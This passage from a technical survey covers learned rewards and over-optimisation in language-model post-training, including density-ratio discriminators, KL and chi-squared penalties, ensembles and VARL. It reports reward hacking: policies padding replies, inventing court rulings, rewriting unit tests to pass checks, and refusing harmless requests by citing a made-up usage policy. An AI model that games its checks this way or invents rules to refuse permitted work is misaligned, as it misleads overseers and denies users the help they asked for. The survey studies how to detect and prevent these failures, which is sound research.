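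Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss of true reward from training on a proxy as growing exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β. In the exact solution, overrating a reply by 0.5 multiplies its odds by 2.7 when β is 0.5 and by 148 when β is 0.1. If true quality is bounded, the loss can't keep growing exponentially, because a policy can do no worse than always write the worst reply.

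The formulas also let a developer estimate, before training, the best possible reward gain for any β and the KL at which it occurs, usually from about a thousand of the starting policy's replies per prompt. On summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-N came close to this limit. PPO, GRPO and DPO gained much less reward for the same KL, so β or KL alone is a poor measure of how strongly a particular algorithm has optimised the reward.

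### What carries over to rewards fitted to demonstrations

The mathematical results on coverage, covariance and heavy tails hold wherever the reward came from, but the fitted curves don't transfer as easily. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was an imperfect copy of the gold model, so a larger proxy or more labels brought it closer to true quality. When the reward is learned from demonstrations, more data brings it closer to the log density ratio, and a policy trained on a frozen ratio with β below 1 still overshoots. The values of a and b, and the rule for setting a KL budget from the number of comparisons, therefore don't apply without adjustment.

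For an exact frozen ratio, the right budget is the KL divergence between the expert and the starting policy. This is 0.83 in the two-reply example and 2 in the length example, however many demonstrations the charity has. The charity could estimate the budget because it equals the average logit that a perfect classifier gives to new demonstrations. The average of a pairwise score would not give the budget, because the score includes an unknown constant for each letter. With either score, though, the charity can compare rollouts with demonstrations for the same letters. If the ratio is exact and the rollouts score higher on average than the adviser's replies, the policy has gone too far.

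A reward model fitted to demonstrations is trained on the expert's replies as well as the policy's, so its errors should be smaller for replies between the two than those of a reward fitted only to the starting policy's replies. It has little data on replies that go further than the expert's. At β = 0.1 in the length example, the policy averages 1,300 words, in a range where neither the adviser nor the starting policy ever wrote. Refitting on new rollouts adds data in that range and stops the reward from favoring extra length, though policies have exploited refitted discriminators too.

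Heavy tails are less of a threat when the ratio is exact. The average of p/π₀ over the starting policy's replies is 1, so the chance that the log ratio exceeds t is at most e^(−t). This limit may not hold for a fitted network, but a developer can bound the reward, as Damani and colleagues did by using D itself as the reward. Rare mistakes are still dangerous when the reward is bounded. The reward that overrated invented court rulings stayed between 0 and 1, yet at β = 0.05 the policy still invented a ruling in 69% of its replies.

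## Training the policy against the reward, frozen or refitted, and recognising exploitation

When the reward is a frozen density ratio, a policy can keep raising its reward by exaggerating the traits that distinguish the adviser's replies from its own earlier rollouts. Refitting should remove that gain, because the exaggerated replies become the rollouts compared with the adviser's replies in the next fit. Experiments comparing frozen and refitted rewards mostly support this, but the most carefully matched one found a large difference in only one of four settings.

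### Refitting on new labels in games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent first learned to copy human play. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, from the agent's own games, and a reward model learned from these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. The agent trained on that reward, the annotator compared new clips, and the reward model trained again on all the labels so far. On the schedule with the most labels, the annotator gave 500 at the start and 6,300 during training, so most of the labels concerned later versions of the agent.

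Some runs also used pairs that needed no annotator. Each pair matched a clip from the initial agent with a random clip from the demonstrations, and the pairwise objective always treated the demonstration as preferred. The first 500 labels produced 1,000 of these pairs. They covered only the initial agent's play, and after that the reward model depended on the annotator.

Agents that learned from both demonstrations and preferences beat imitation alone in most of the games. On Private Eye, however, preferences greatly reduced performance unless the automatic pairs were also used. On Enduro, where the human expert played fairly poorly, the demonstrations made the agent worse. Ibarz and colleagues also report some reward hacking. In most of their experiments, the annotator was a program that chose according to the true game score, so the new labels were more reliable than a person's would be.

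Refitting can make things worse when the new labels are wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents whose observed reward includes a bonus they can exploit. A reward model that kept learning from those observations would learn the bonus, so in one comparison the researchers froze the reward model after pretraining and let the policy continue training. This prevented reward hacking where the model had already captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor environment it had not, and the policy hacked the reward and its performance collapsed. In one training run, the predicted return rose far above any return the agent could have earned.

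The charity's labels are safer in this respect. A rollout that exploits the reward still gets the label "policy", so the next fit lowers its score. The drawback is that a good rollout gets the same label.

### A frozen discriminator in distillation

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compares frozen and refitted rewards in generative adversarial distillation (GAD). For the frozen reward, the researchers gave the student one epoch of SFT, trained the discriminator for two epochs on that student's replies, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's replies on the main test set averaged 329. With a refitted discriminator, the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking in about 2,400 steps of training.

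The refitted students still wrote longer replies than the teacher. On the main test set, the five students averaged between 372 and 439 tokens. On Dolly, a set of instructions outside the training data, the teacher averaged 149 tokens and the students 201 to 263. The researchers suggest that GAD preserves a student's typical reply length from before training. That explains part of the excess, but every student's replies on the main test set also grew, by 11% to 36%. A discriminator that kept up with the student perfectly would have penalised this growth. The researchers also reported only checkpoints with acceptable reply lengths, so other checkpoints may have been further from the teacher.

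### The matched test in PARED

PARED, where the reward is a logistic model on eight features, provides a cleaner comparison. Wiliński and colleagues trained two policies from the same SFT model for 1,250 steps each, with the same features and the same procedure for the first fit. In one run they froze the discriminator after the first fit. In the other they refitted it on every batch, giving half the weight to the initial data and half to rollouts from the last 30 steps with their matching demonstrations.

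They tracked the discriminator by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random held-out demonstration above a random rollout. An AUC of 1 means it always scores the demonstration higher, and 0.5 is chance. The table also gives the distance between the policy's and the expert's length distributions, which is the average number of tokens by which reply lengths would have to change for the two to match.

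| | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Distance from expert lengths, adult readers | 948 tokens | 174 tokens |
| Distance from expert lengths, child readers | 987 tokens | 133 tokens |
| Final AUC | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

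The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. By the end of training, the frozen discriminator ranked the policy's overlong replies above the expert's more than 90% of the time.

The weights show why length was worth pursuing. The discriminator measures length in units of 2,048 tokens, so 574 tokens is 0.280 and 1,480 is 0.723. For adult readers, the frozen logit had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. Ignoring interactions with other features, growing from the first length to the second changed the logit by

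2.57 × (0.723 − 0.280) + 2.75 × (0.723² − 0.280²) ≈ 1.14 + 1.22 ≈ 2.4

which multiplies the odds that the discriminator gives to "expert" by more than ten. The interactions matter too. Length multiplied by the helpfulness rating had a weight of −1.78, and length multiplied by the harmlessness rating had one of +2.68. For a reply rated 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, these two terms together add another 0.4.

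The policy's reward was log D, which flattens as D approaches 1. For a reply that starts at D = 0.5, the extra length raises log D from −0.69 to −0.09, a gain of 0.6. With a KL weight of 0.01, this gain multiplies the reply's odds in the exact solution by e^60, so the penalty was far too weak to hold the length down.

The weights favoured length even though the SFT model already wrote slightly more than the expert, possibly because the discriminator had very little to learn from. After SFT, its AUC at the start of the refitted run was only 0.52, compared with 0.83 when training began from the original model. When a classifier is fitted to two nearly identical sets of replies, its weights depend on tiny differences and can be badly wrong for replies three times the usual length. This would also explain why the frozen reward did much less harm without SFT.

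The policy trained on the frozen reward won 58.1% of comparisons against the original model, down from 79.0% for the SFT model it started from. Training on the frozen reward had apparently undone much of what SFT achieved. The policy trained with the refitted reward beat the frozen-reward policy 84.2% of the time. A judge that simply preferred long replies would have favoured the frozen-reward policy, so that common bias can't explain the result.

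The other settings look very different. Wiliński and colleagues repeated the comparison from the original model and with length removed from the features.

| Starting point | Features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original model | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| SFT model | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

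With all eight features and no SFT, the frozen run's replies stayed close to the expert's in length, and a direct comparison of the two policies was inconclusive (53.4% for the refitted reward, with an interval that includes 50%). Without the length feature, the two methods performed alike from either starting point. The remaining features are all bounded, and a policy that raises the two quality ratings will probably write better replies, so refitting has less to correct.

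The evidence for refitting is therefore strong where the reward contains a feature that the policy can push far beyond the expert's range, but weak elsewhere. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from judging a limited number of replies, and another training run might give different results.

### What refitting costs

Refitting the reward during training changes what the policy is optimising. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), a policy that generates chords earns part of its reward, −log(1 − D), from a discriminator trained on real music. According to the paper, changes in the discriminator destabilise the policy's training, and a discriminator that learns too fast stops giving useful rewards. The method updates the discriminator once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps, and after that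 only when the policy's average reward from it exceeds 1.0. A single piece earns 1.0 when D is 0.63, so from then on the discriminator learns only while the policy is doing well at passing its music off as real.

Under this schedule, a policy can exploit the discriminator for as long as its average reward stays below the threshold. A discriminator refitted only on new rollouts can also stop detecting earlier faults, which is why Ma and colleagues keep old rollouts. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability from refitting, but their discriminator has only 44 feature weights, and the initial data always counts for half of the total weight in its training. A neural discriminator that takes whole replies as input is harder to keep stable.

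### The case for learning the reward separately

Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that developers should not learn the reward and the policy together. A reward adapted to one policy depends on that policy's behaviour, so a developer may be unable to reuse it for the next model or correct it without training again. And if the policy never tries a good behaviour, the learned reward may never assign it a high value.

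Malomgré and Simoens would instead learn a score from expert data, and from counterexamples where available, that measures how consistent behaviour is with the expert's. A separate, adjustable function would turn the score into a reward. Automated auditors would then look for behaviour that the reward scores wrongly, and human experts would correct the most important errors. Each correction would have to pass tests against known good behaviour before it went into the next version. All of this could happen without training a policy. They report no experiments.

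A score of this kind could avoid the overshoot of a frozen density ratio. In the example where the adviser averages 400 words and the starting policy 300, both with a standard deviation of 50, suppose the score is the adviser's log-probability for a length. The score then peaks at 400 words, and at β = 0.1 the exact solution averages 391 words, compared with 1,300 for the frozen ratio. But the standard deviation falls from 50 words to 15, because the policy concentrates on the adviser's most typical length. With real text, the log-probability of a whole reply also usually falls as the reply gets longer, so short replies could score well regardless of their content.

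Learning without rollouts also brings back the problem that rollouts were meant to solve. Malomgré and Simoens accept that, without counterexamples, behaviour outside the expert data is "only implicitly negative". The reward model then cannot learn from the adviser's file which of the policy's actual faults to penalise.

PARED's results give some support to both sides. A developer who read the frozen discriminator's weights before training could have seen the large terms for length and removed the feature. A frozen reward without that feature did about as well as a refitted one. However, this discriminator had 44 weights on named properties. Nobody can read a neural discriminator's weights that way, so an auditor would have to search for replies that score too highly.

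Rewards learned alongside one policy can sometimes be useful for other purposes. Fanconi and colleagues used reward models trained with two other language models to choose among 16 answers from a Qwen2.5-7B model. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations they tried, by between 1.9 and 13.0 percentage points. But choosing among 16 answers puts much less optimisation pressure on a reward than training a new policy does.

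*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* follows up a 2023 finding by McKinney and colleagues that rewards learned during training can fail to train a new policy from a different random start. Its repaired rewards could generally train such a policy, but in a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the reward's designers had used while repairing it. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps. A charity that wants to reuse a reward should therefore record how many steps the original policy trained on it.

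### Reading the signs during training

Since the average reward can rise while quality falls, the charity needs other measurements. AUC is useful, but its interpretation depends on whether the reward is frozen. In the three-reply example, the adviser sends A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives the AUC for three policies, first with the ideal reward for the starting policy and then with the ideal reward for the policy being measured.

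| Policy | AUC, frozen reward | AUC, refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Policy that matches the adviser | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy that always sends A | 0.35 | 0.65 |

With the frozen reward, an AUC below 0.5 means that the policy outscores the expert, as it did in PARED's frozen run. This is a warning sign even though the adviser might send any of the policy's replies. With the refitted reward, the AUC rises again if the policy over-optimises and stops sending B and C, because the adviser still sends them. A high AUC can therefore mean either that the policy doesn't yet match the adviser or that it has over-optimised. If the AUC of a refitted reward stays well below 0.5, the discriminator is lagging behind the policy and needs more updates.

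An AUC near 0.5 is also ambiguous. The policy may match the expert, the discriminator may be too weak to detect a difference, or its input may not contain one. In PARED's refitted run, the final AUC was close to chance, yet the policy's replies were still 22% longer than the demonstrations on average. Accuracy, the share of replies labelled correctly, has the further weakness that a discriminator labelling every reply "expert" scores exactly 50% when the classes are equal in size.

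Fanconi and colleagues therefore plot R-AIRL's learned reward together with the discriminator's accuracy and the policy's accuracy on held-out questions. They treat discriminator accuracy near 50% as meaningful only if the policy is also answering more questions correctly. If the reward rises or discriminator accuracy falls without a lasting gain in correct answers, they conclude that the reward has become decoupled from the task. They found this more often when the reward model scored more of the tokens. Because the correct answers were not used in training, the policy's accuracy could reveal a failure that looked like success on the other two curves.

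The charity has no answer key for its letters, but it could follow a similar procedure.

1. Before training, set aside some letters with the adviser's replies and never use them to fit the reward. Check how closely the reward follows simple properties such as length. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted a discriminator to length and topics alone, its scores had a correlation with length of 0.94 for adult readers and 0.92 for children.
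2. Record the quality, length and variety of the SFT model's replies to these letters. This is the baseline that training has to beat. A comparison with the original model alone would have made PARED's frozen run look like an improvement.
3. Every 50 steps or so, have the policy answer the same letters and calculate the AUC. If it is near 0.5, train a new discriminator from scratch on some of these replies and test it on the rest. If the new one can tell the policy from the adviser, the old one was too weak or out of date.
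4. Compare the full distribution of lengths with the adviser's, since two very different distributions can share an average. Look for other habits that grow steadily, such as extra caveats or repeated advice.
5. Have the policy answer each letter several times. If the answers become nearly identical while the adviser's replies to similar letters vary, the policy has settled on a few high-scoring patterns.
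6. Ask a judge that had no part in training to compare the policy's replies with the SFT model's. The judge should see each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever reply comes first.

The result of the last step determines how to interpret the others. Longer replies may be an improvement if the judge prefers them to the SFT model's and a housing adviser agrees with the judge on a sample. If the learned reward keeps rising while the judge prefers the policy's replies less often, the charity should stop training and go back to an earlier checkpoint. This works only if the judge remains independent. Wiliński and colleagues used one model to rate helpfulness and harmlessness for the reward and a model from a different family to judge the results. Once a developer has used a judge to choose the best of many checkpoints, the judge's score for that checkpoint is likely to be too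 high, so a final comparison needs new letters or another judge.

### Reconstructing the reward after training

If the charity receives a trained policy without its training records, none of these curves will be available. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, work backwards from the finished policy to a reward that would explain how training changed it. For each prompt, they take one reply from the trained model and four from the model as it was before. A network R learns to pick out the trained model's reply, giving reply i the probability

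exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j)

where the sum covers all five replies. As with the pairwise loss, the best score is a log density ratio plus a constant for each prompt, here with the trained model in the adviser's place and the earlier model in the policy's. Anyone with both sets of weights could calculate the ratio directly, but the network needs only samples of text, and Beigi and colleagues can take it apart afterwards.

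They tested the method on Llama-2-7B policies trained with five known reward models, which were built for human preferences rather than for comparing an expert with a policy. The reconstructed and original rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. Their top-scoring tenths of replies, where exploitation is most likely, overlapped by about 91%. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original trained policies, so the judge showed little preference between them.

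Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to see what the reconstructed reward depends on. This network rewrites the reward model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and the reward becomes a sum of contributions from these features. They collect a small set of replies known to exploit the reward, and flag any feature whose average contribution there is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. For policies that had learned to write too much, they flagged 22 features, covering elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. For policies that refused too often, they flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

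The flagged part of the reward distinguished exploitative replies from other replies with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward the policy was trained on. Beigi and colleagues then trained the policies further with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the policies became slightly better at refusing harmful ones.

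The method could be especially useful after training with a refitted reward, though Beigi and colleagues did not test this. Each discriminator captures only the differences that remained at one point in training, and the last may give every reply nearly the same score. Comparing the policy before and after training would show the combined effect of all the discriminators. But the reconstructed reward reflects every change from training, and separating the good from the bad takes about 100 to 500 labelled examples of exploitation. The charity would therefore first have to notice a problem, such as the policy inventing court rulings. The method would then help it find the features responsible.

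## Limiting exploitation with penalties, ensembles and independent checks

A developer can repair a trained policy only after someone has noticed a fault. The charity can make faults less likely by penalising the policy for moving away from a trusted one, combining several learned rewards, or adding a check that does not depend on the learned reward.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far training can multiply the odds of a fault. Suppose the reference policy commits some fault with probability h, and the learned reward scores faulty replies g points above the rest. Under the exact solution, the fault stays below a share t of replies (for t above h) if

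β ≥ g / log( [t/(1 − t)] · [(1 − h)/h] )

For the invented court rulings, h was one in 10,000 and g was 0.5, so a β of 0.11 keeps them below 1%. If the reference invented rulings once in 200 replies, β would have to be 0.72 to stay under the same limit.

This formula works only for a known fault. For unknown faults, the charity can use the result of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which also covers the case where one reward trains the policy and another judges it. The charity samples replies from the starting policy and scores each with the learned reward r and an independent judge. It then predicts the judge's average score after training by weighting the judge's scores in proportion to exp(r/β). Suppose that of 100 replies, 80 are ordinary and score 0 on both measures, 19 are good and score 1 on both, and one is padded, with a learned reward of 1.5 and a judge's score of −1. The judge's average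 is 0.18 before training, and the predicted average is 0.50 at β = 0.5, 0.42 at β = 0.25 and −0.77 at β = 0.1. The prediction is highest near β = 0.4, so the charity should choose a value close to that. The prediction doesn't account for faults that are absent from the sample, and it becomes noisier as β falls.

The right β also depends on whether the reward is frozen or refitted. With a frozen density ratio, any β below 1 makes the policy overshoot the expert, even if the ratio is exact. A small β brings the policy closer to the expert when the reward is refitted.

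A penalty can also preserve the wrong behaviour. If a checker gives correct and exploitative answers the same reward, the exact solution to the penalised objective multiplies their probabilities under the reference policy by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) concludes that the penalty helps only if the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without it. In one of its experiments, training by itself was suppressing exploitation, but raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

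Other experiments also found limited benefits from the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it let policies reach a higher proxy score at a given KL, but not a higher gold score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. Its own method, which holds back only the updates for which the reward is unreliable, reached a higher peak true reward.

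Changing the penalty during training may work better than fixing it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways to change it. One divides the penalty's weight, β, by i in round i and keeps the original reference policy. The other keeps β fixed and makes the latest policy the new reference after each round. If every round reached its optimum, both would produce the same policies. In practice, lowering β beat a fixed β, and resetting the reference beat both. The paper attributes this to the policy staying near the region where the reward was last accurate. But resetting doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total. After ten rounds at β = 1, the policy can be as far from the start as one trained at β = 0.1.

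Early stopping limits how far the policy moves without a penalty, but the developer needs to know when to stop. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics using its own answer to "Is the answer correct?" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Stopping when accuracy on known answers peaked would have avoided the collapse, but the evaluator would still have had the same weakness. The charity also has no answer key for finding that peak.

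### Penalising chi-squared divergence

*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the policy's replies. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it hardly penalises a small number of replies that the reference almost never writes. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that wrote something overrated in 1% of its replies had a KL of 0.08, and the one that did so in one reply out of 100,000 had a KL of 0.00015. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 for both.

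The paper also proves a lower bound on the true reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations over the starting policy's replies, and let r be their correlation there. The learned reward is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. No policy can raise the average of such an error by more than √χ², so

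true gain ≥ ( learned gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the learned reward rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, which does not guarantee any improvement. A penalty based on this bound would be √χ² multiplied by σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward. The charity could estimate r by having the adviser rate a sample of the starting policy's replies.

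For a robot, *Correlated Proxies* recommends comparing how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. In simulated insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

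| | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared between states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

For a language model that writes a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states and actions, so only the switch from KL to chi-squared matters. The gain from that switch is smaller than the variation between runs. The charity also couldn't choose the best weight this way, because doing so requires the true reward.

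A chi-squared penalty can stop the policy from matching the expert. In the length example, where the adviser averages 400 words and the starting policy 300, matching the adviser raises the frozen log ratio by 4 points. The chi-squared divergence is about 54, and with r at 0.8 the suggested penalty is 8.8 points, more than twice the gain. The policy would stop well short of the adviser's usual length.

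### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

If several reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should reduce how much a policy gains by exploiting each mistake. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two methods are pessimistic because they lower a reply's score when the models disagree.

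They used Gao and colleagues' setup, but made a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. In best-of-N selection, both pessimistic rules prevented over-optimisation, while the mean did not. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a KL weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models, to compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members had separate ones. In best-of-N summarisation, summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons with the SFT model's. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate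 pretraining.

Even the more varied ensembles rewarded the same flaws. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward measured quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it measured factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, so disagreement between them doesn't reveal the error.

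Pairwise rewards are also difficult to combine because each model can add its own constant to the scores for a letter. If one model scores every reply to a letter ten points below the others, the minimum is that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. With GRPO, the charity could instead subtract each model's average score over the group of rollouts before combining the scores.

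Ensembles did worse in some later results. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a policy trained on three reward models with a variance penalty won about 6% of comparisons, against 60% for the paper's own method. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the judgements of four different language models, and accuracy still collapsed late in training.

A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows when averaging works. Suppose we draw n reward models independently from the same training process and train the best policy for their average. As n grows, this policy's true reward approaches the true reward of the best policy for the mean reward, which is the average over every model the process could produce. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models' errors average to zero, the mean reward is the true reward. Otherwise, the shared error remains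 however many models we add. For example, if the models overrate padding by 1 point on average, with independent errors of 0.5, averaging 25 models reduces the independent part to 0.1 but leaves the 1 point unchanged. At β = 0.1, that point multiplies the odds of padding by about 22,000.

The theorem doesn't establish how many models are enough. The constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute reward. For M = 1, this is about 7 when β = 1 and about 5 billion when β = 0.1.

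No published work appears to test whether averaging discriminators prevents over-optimisation of expert-versus-policy rewards. In the closest work, Żołna and colleagues proposed mixing the rewards from up to four discriminators, but each had different positives and negatives, and the aim was to deal with good rollouts labelled as bad. An ensemble would probably help less here than with human preferences. Discriminators trained on the same file could memorise different details, and averaging would reduce that noise, but they would all learn that the adviser adds case numbers. They also all approximate the same density ratio, so a policy trained on a frozen average would still overshoot.

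*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a model to find bad replies that the reward scores highly, then adds those replies to the reward's training data. Refitting an expert-versus-policy reward already does something similar with the policy's own rollouts.

### Known answers and outside judges

Rentschler and Roberts prevented most of the late collapse by showing the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the training problems. With answers for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. A policy that learns to sound convincing loses reward on those problems, and it can't distinguish them from the others.

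Checking a policy's outputs with an independent judge protects less against exploitation than checking them against a known correct answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Policies trained on judges that scored without reasoning soon got worse by the gold standard. Policies trained on reasoning judges scored very well by refusing the request, making up a usage policy that prohibited it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in training. On a creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred one of these policies, with 8 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Adding a KL penalty during training did not help.

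### VARL: multiplying a checker by a discriminator

Damani and colleagues designed VARL for tasks where a program can verify part of what matters. The reward is

R(x, y) = V(x, y) · D(φ(y), x)

where V is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's score for the features selected by φ. Since failing outputs earn nothing, the average reward for a prompt is

E[R] = P(V = 1) · E[ D | V = 1 ]

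which is the pass rate times the mean score among passing outputs. A policy that passes 60% of the time with a mean score of 0.5 earns 0.30. No failing output can earn more than a passing one, but a policy can still gain by passing less often. A pass rate of 50% with a mean score of 0.7 earns 0.35.

The discriminator's score affects the reward only when an output passes, so Damani and colleagues train the discriminator only on passing outputs and the demonstrations. It then learns how correct model outputs differ from the expert's, rather than how to recognise obvious failures.

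They tested VARL on three tasks. The first was fixing bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations and unit tests as the check. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and its edits stayed about as small as the human ones. Training on the unit tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to.

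In the second task, story writing, a story passed the check if a Gemini model preferred it to a human's story for the same prompt. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the check alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

The third task, Countdown-Code, had a checker that the model could exploit. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returns one file with its solution and one with the test, so it can pass by rewriting the test. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy by running each solution against the original test, and exploitation as the difference between the pass rate on the checker and true accuracy. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the original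 test, with an exploitation rate of about 1%. When they trained on the checker alone after SFT, the exploitation rate was above 96% at all three KL weights they tried (0, 0.001 and 0.01).

These KL weights were too small to matter. If the SFT model rewrote the test in 5% of its outputs, a policy that always did so would have a KL of about 3. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.03, while passing the test adds 1 to the reward. Damani and colleagues add that an output that rewrites the test can otherwise resemble the SFT model's usual text token by token, which keeps its KL low.

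VARL worked even though 10% of the demonstrations, which came from the model o4-mini, exploited the checker. If half of the policy's passing outputs also exploit it, an ideal discriminator gives those outputs a D of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and the honest ones 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Exploitation rose around step 30 of training, then quickly fell. By this calculation it should have settled near 10%, because below that level the ideal discriminator gives exploits a higher D than honest outputs. It may have fallen further because the discriminator also trained on old rollouts, including those from the surge. The policy may also have stopped producing exploits for training to reinforce.

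Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two scores instead of multiplying them. Adding worked about as well on bug fixing but much worse on Countdown-Code. The following example shows why. It assumes that the discriminator gives exploits a score of 0.05 and honest attempts 0.5.

| Output | V | D | V × D | V + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the test | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
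| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they earn 0.10 on average under multiplication, twice as much as rewriting the test. Under addition they earn 0.70, less than the 1.05 for rewriting the test. Addition favours honest attempts only when they succeed more than 55% of the time. Bug fixing had no such easy exploit, and both rules rewarded small edits.

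In these experiments the policy learned the task from the checker's reward, and the discriminator mainly kept the policy from exploiting the checker. When Damani and colleagues trained on the discriminator's score alone, accuracy did not improve on bug fixing and hardly improved on Countdown-Code. VARL's results are therefore good evidence for using demonstrations to protect an imperfect checker, but not for using them to replace one. This protection also requires the exploit to be visible in the discriminator's input, which here included the test file.

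### Choosing safeguards for two kinds of letter

Suppose the charity has a program that looks up every statute and deadline a reply cites and fails the reply if any is wrong. This is a partial verifier, because a reply that cites nothing passes automatically. The charity should multiply the program's result by the score of a refitted discriminator whose inputs include whether the reply cites the law.

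Suppose the adviser cites a statute in 60% of replies, while the policy has learned to leave citations out of 90% of its passing replies. A discriminator whose only input is whether a reply cites a statute gives a D of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 0.31, to replies without citations and 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 0.86, to replies with them. Replies with citations then earn more on average as long as more than 36% of them pass. Before training, the charity should also remove any of the adviser's replies that lack a needed citation.

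A reply that cites a real statute but misapplies it could still pass the program and resemble the adviser's work, so the charity needs the adviser to read a random sample of passing replies. If one in 50 has such a fault, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) builds such audits into training for a task where the checker rewards copied hints as much as correct answers. A KL penalty can be small here. Damani and colleagues used none on two of their tasks and a weight of 0.001 for stories, where training was unstable without a penalty.

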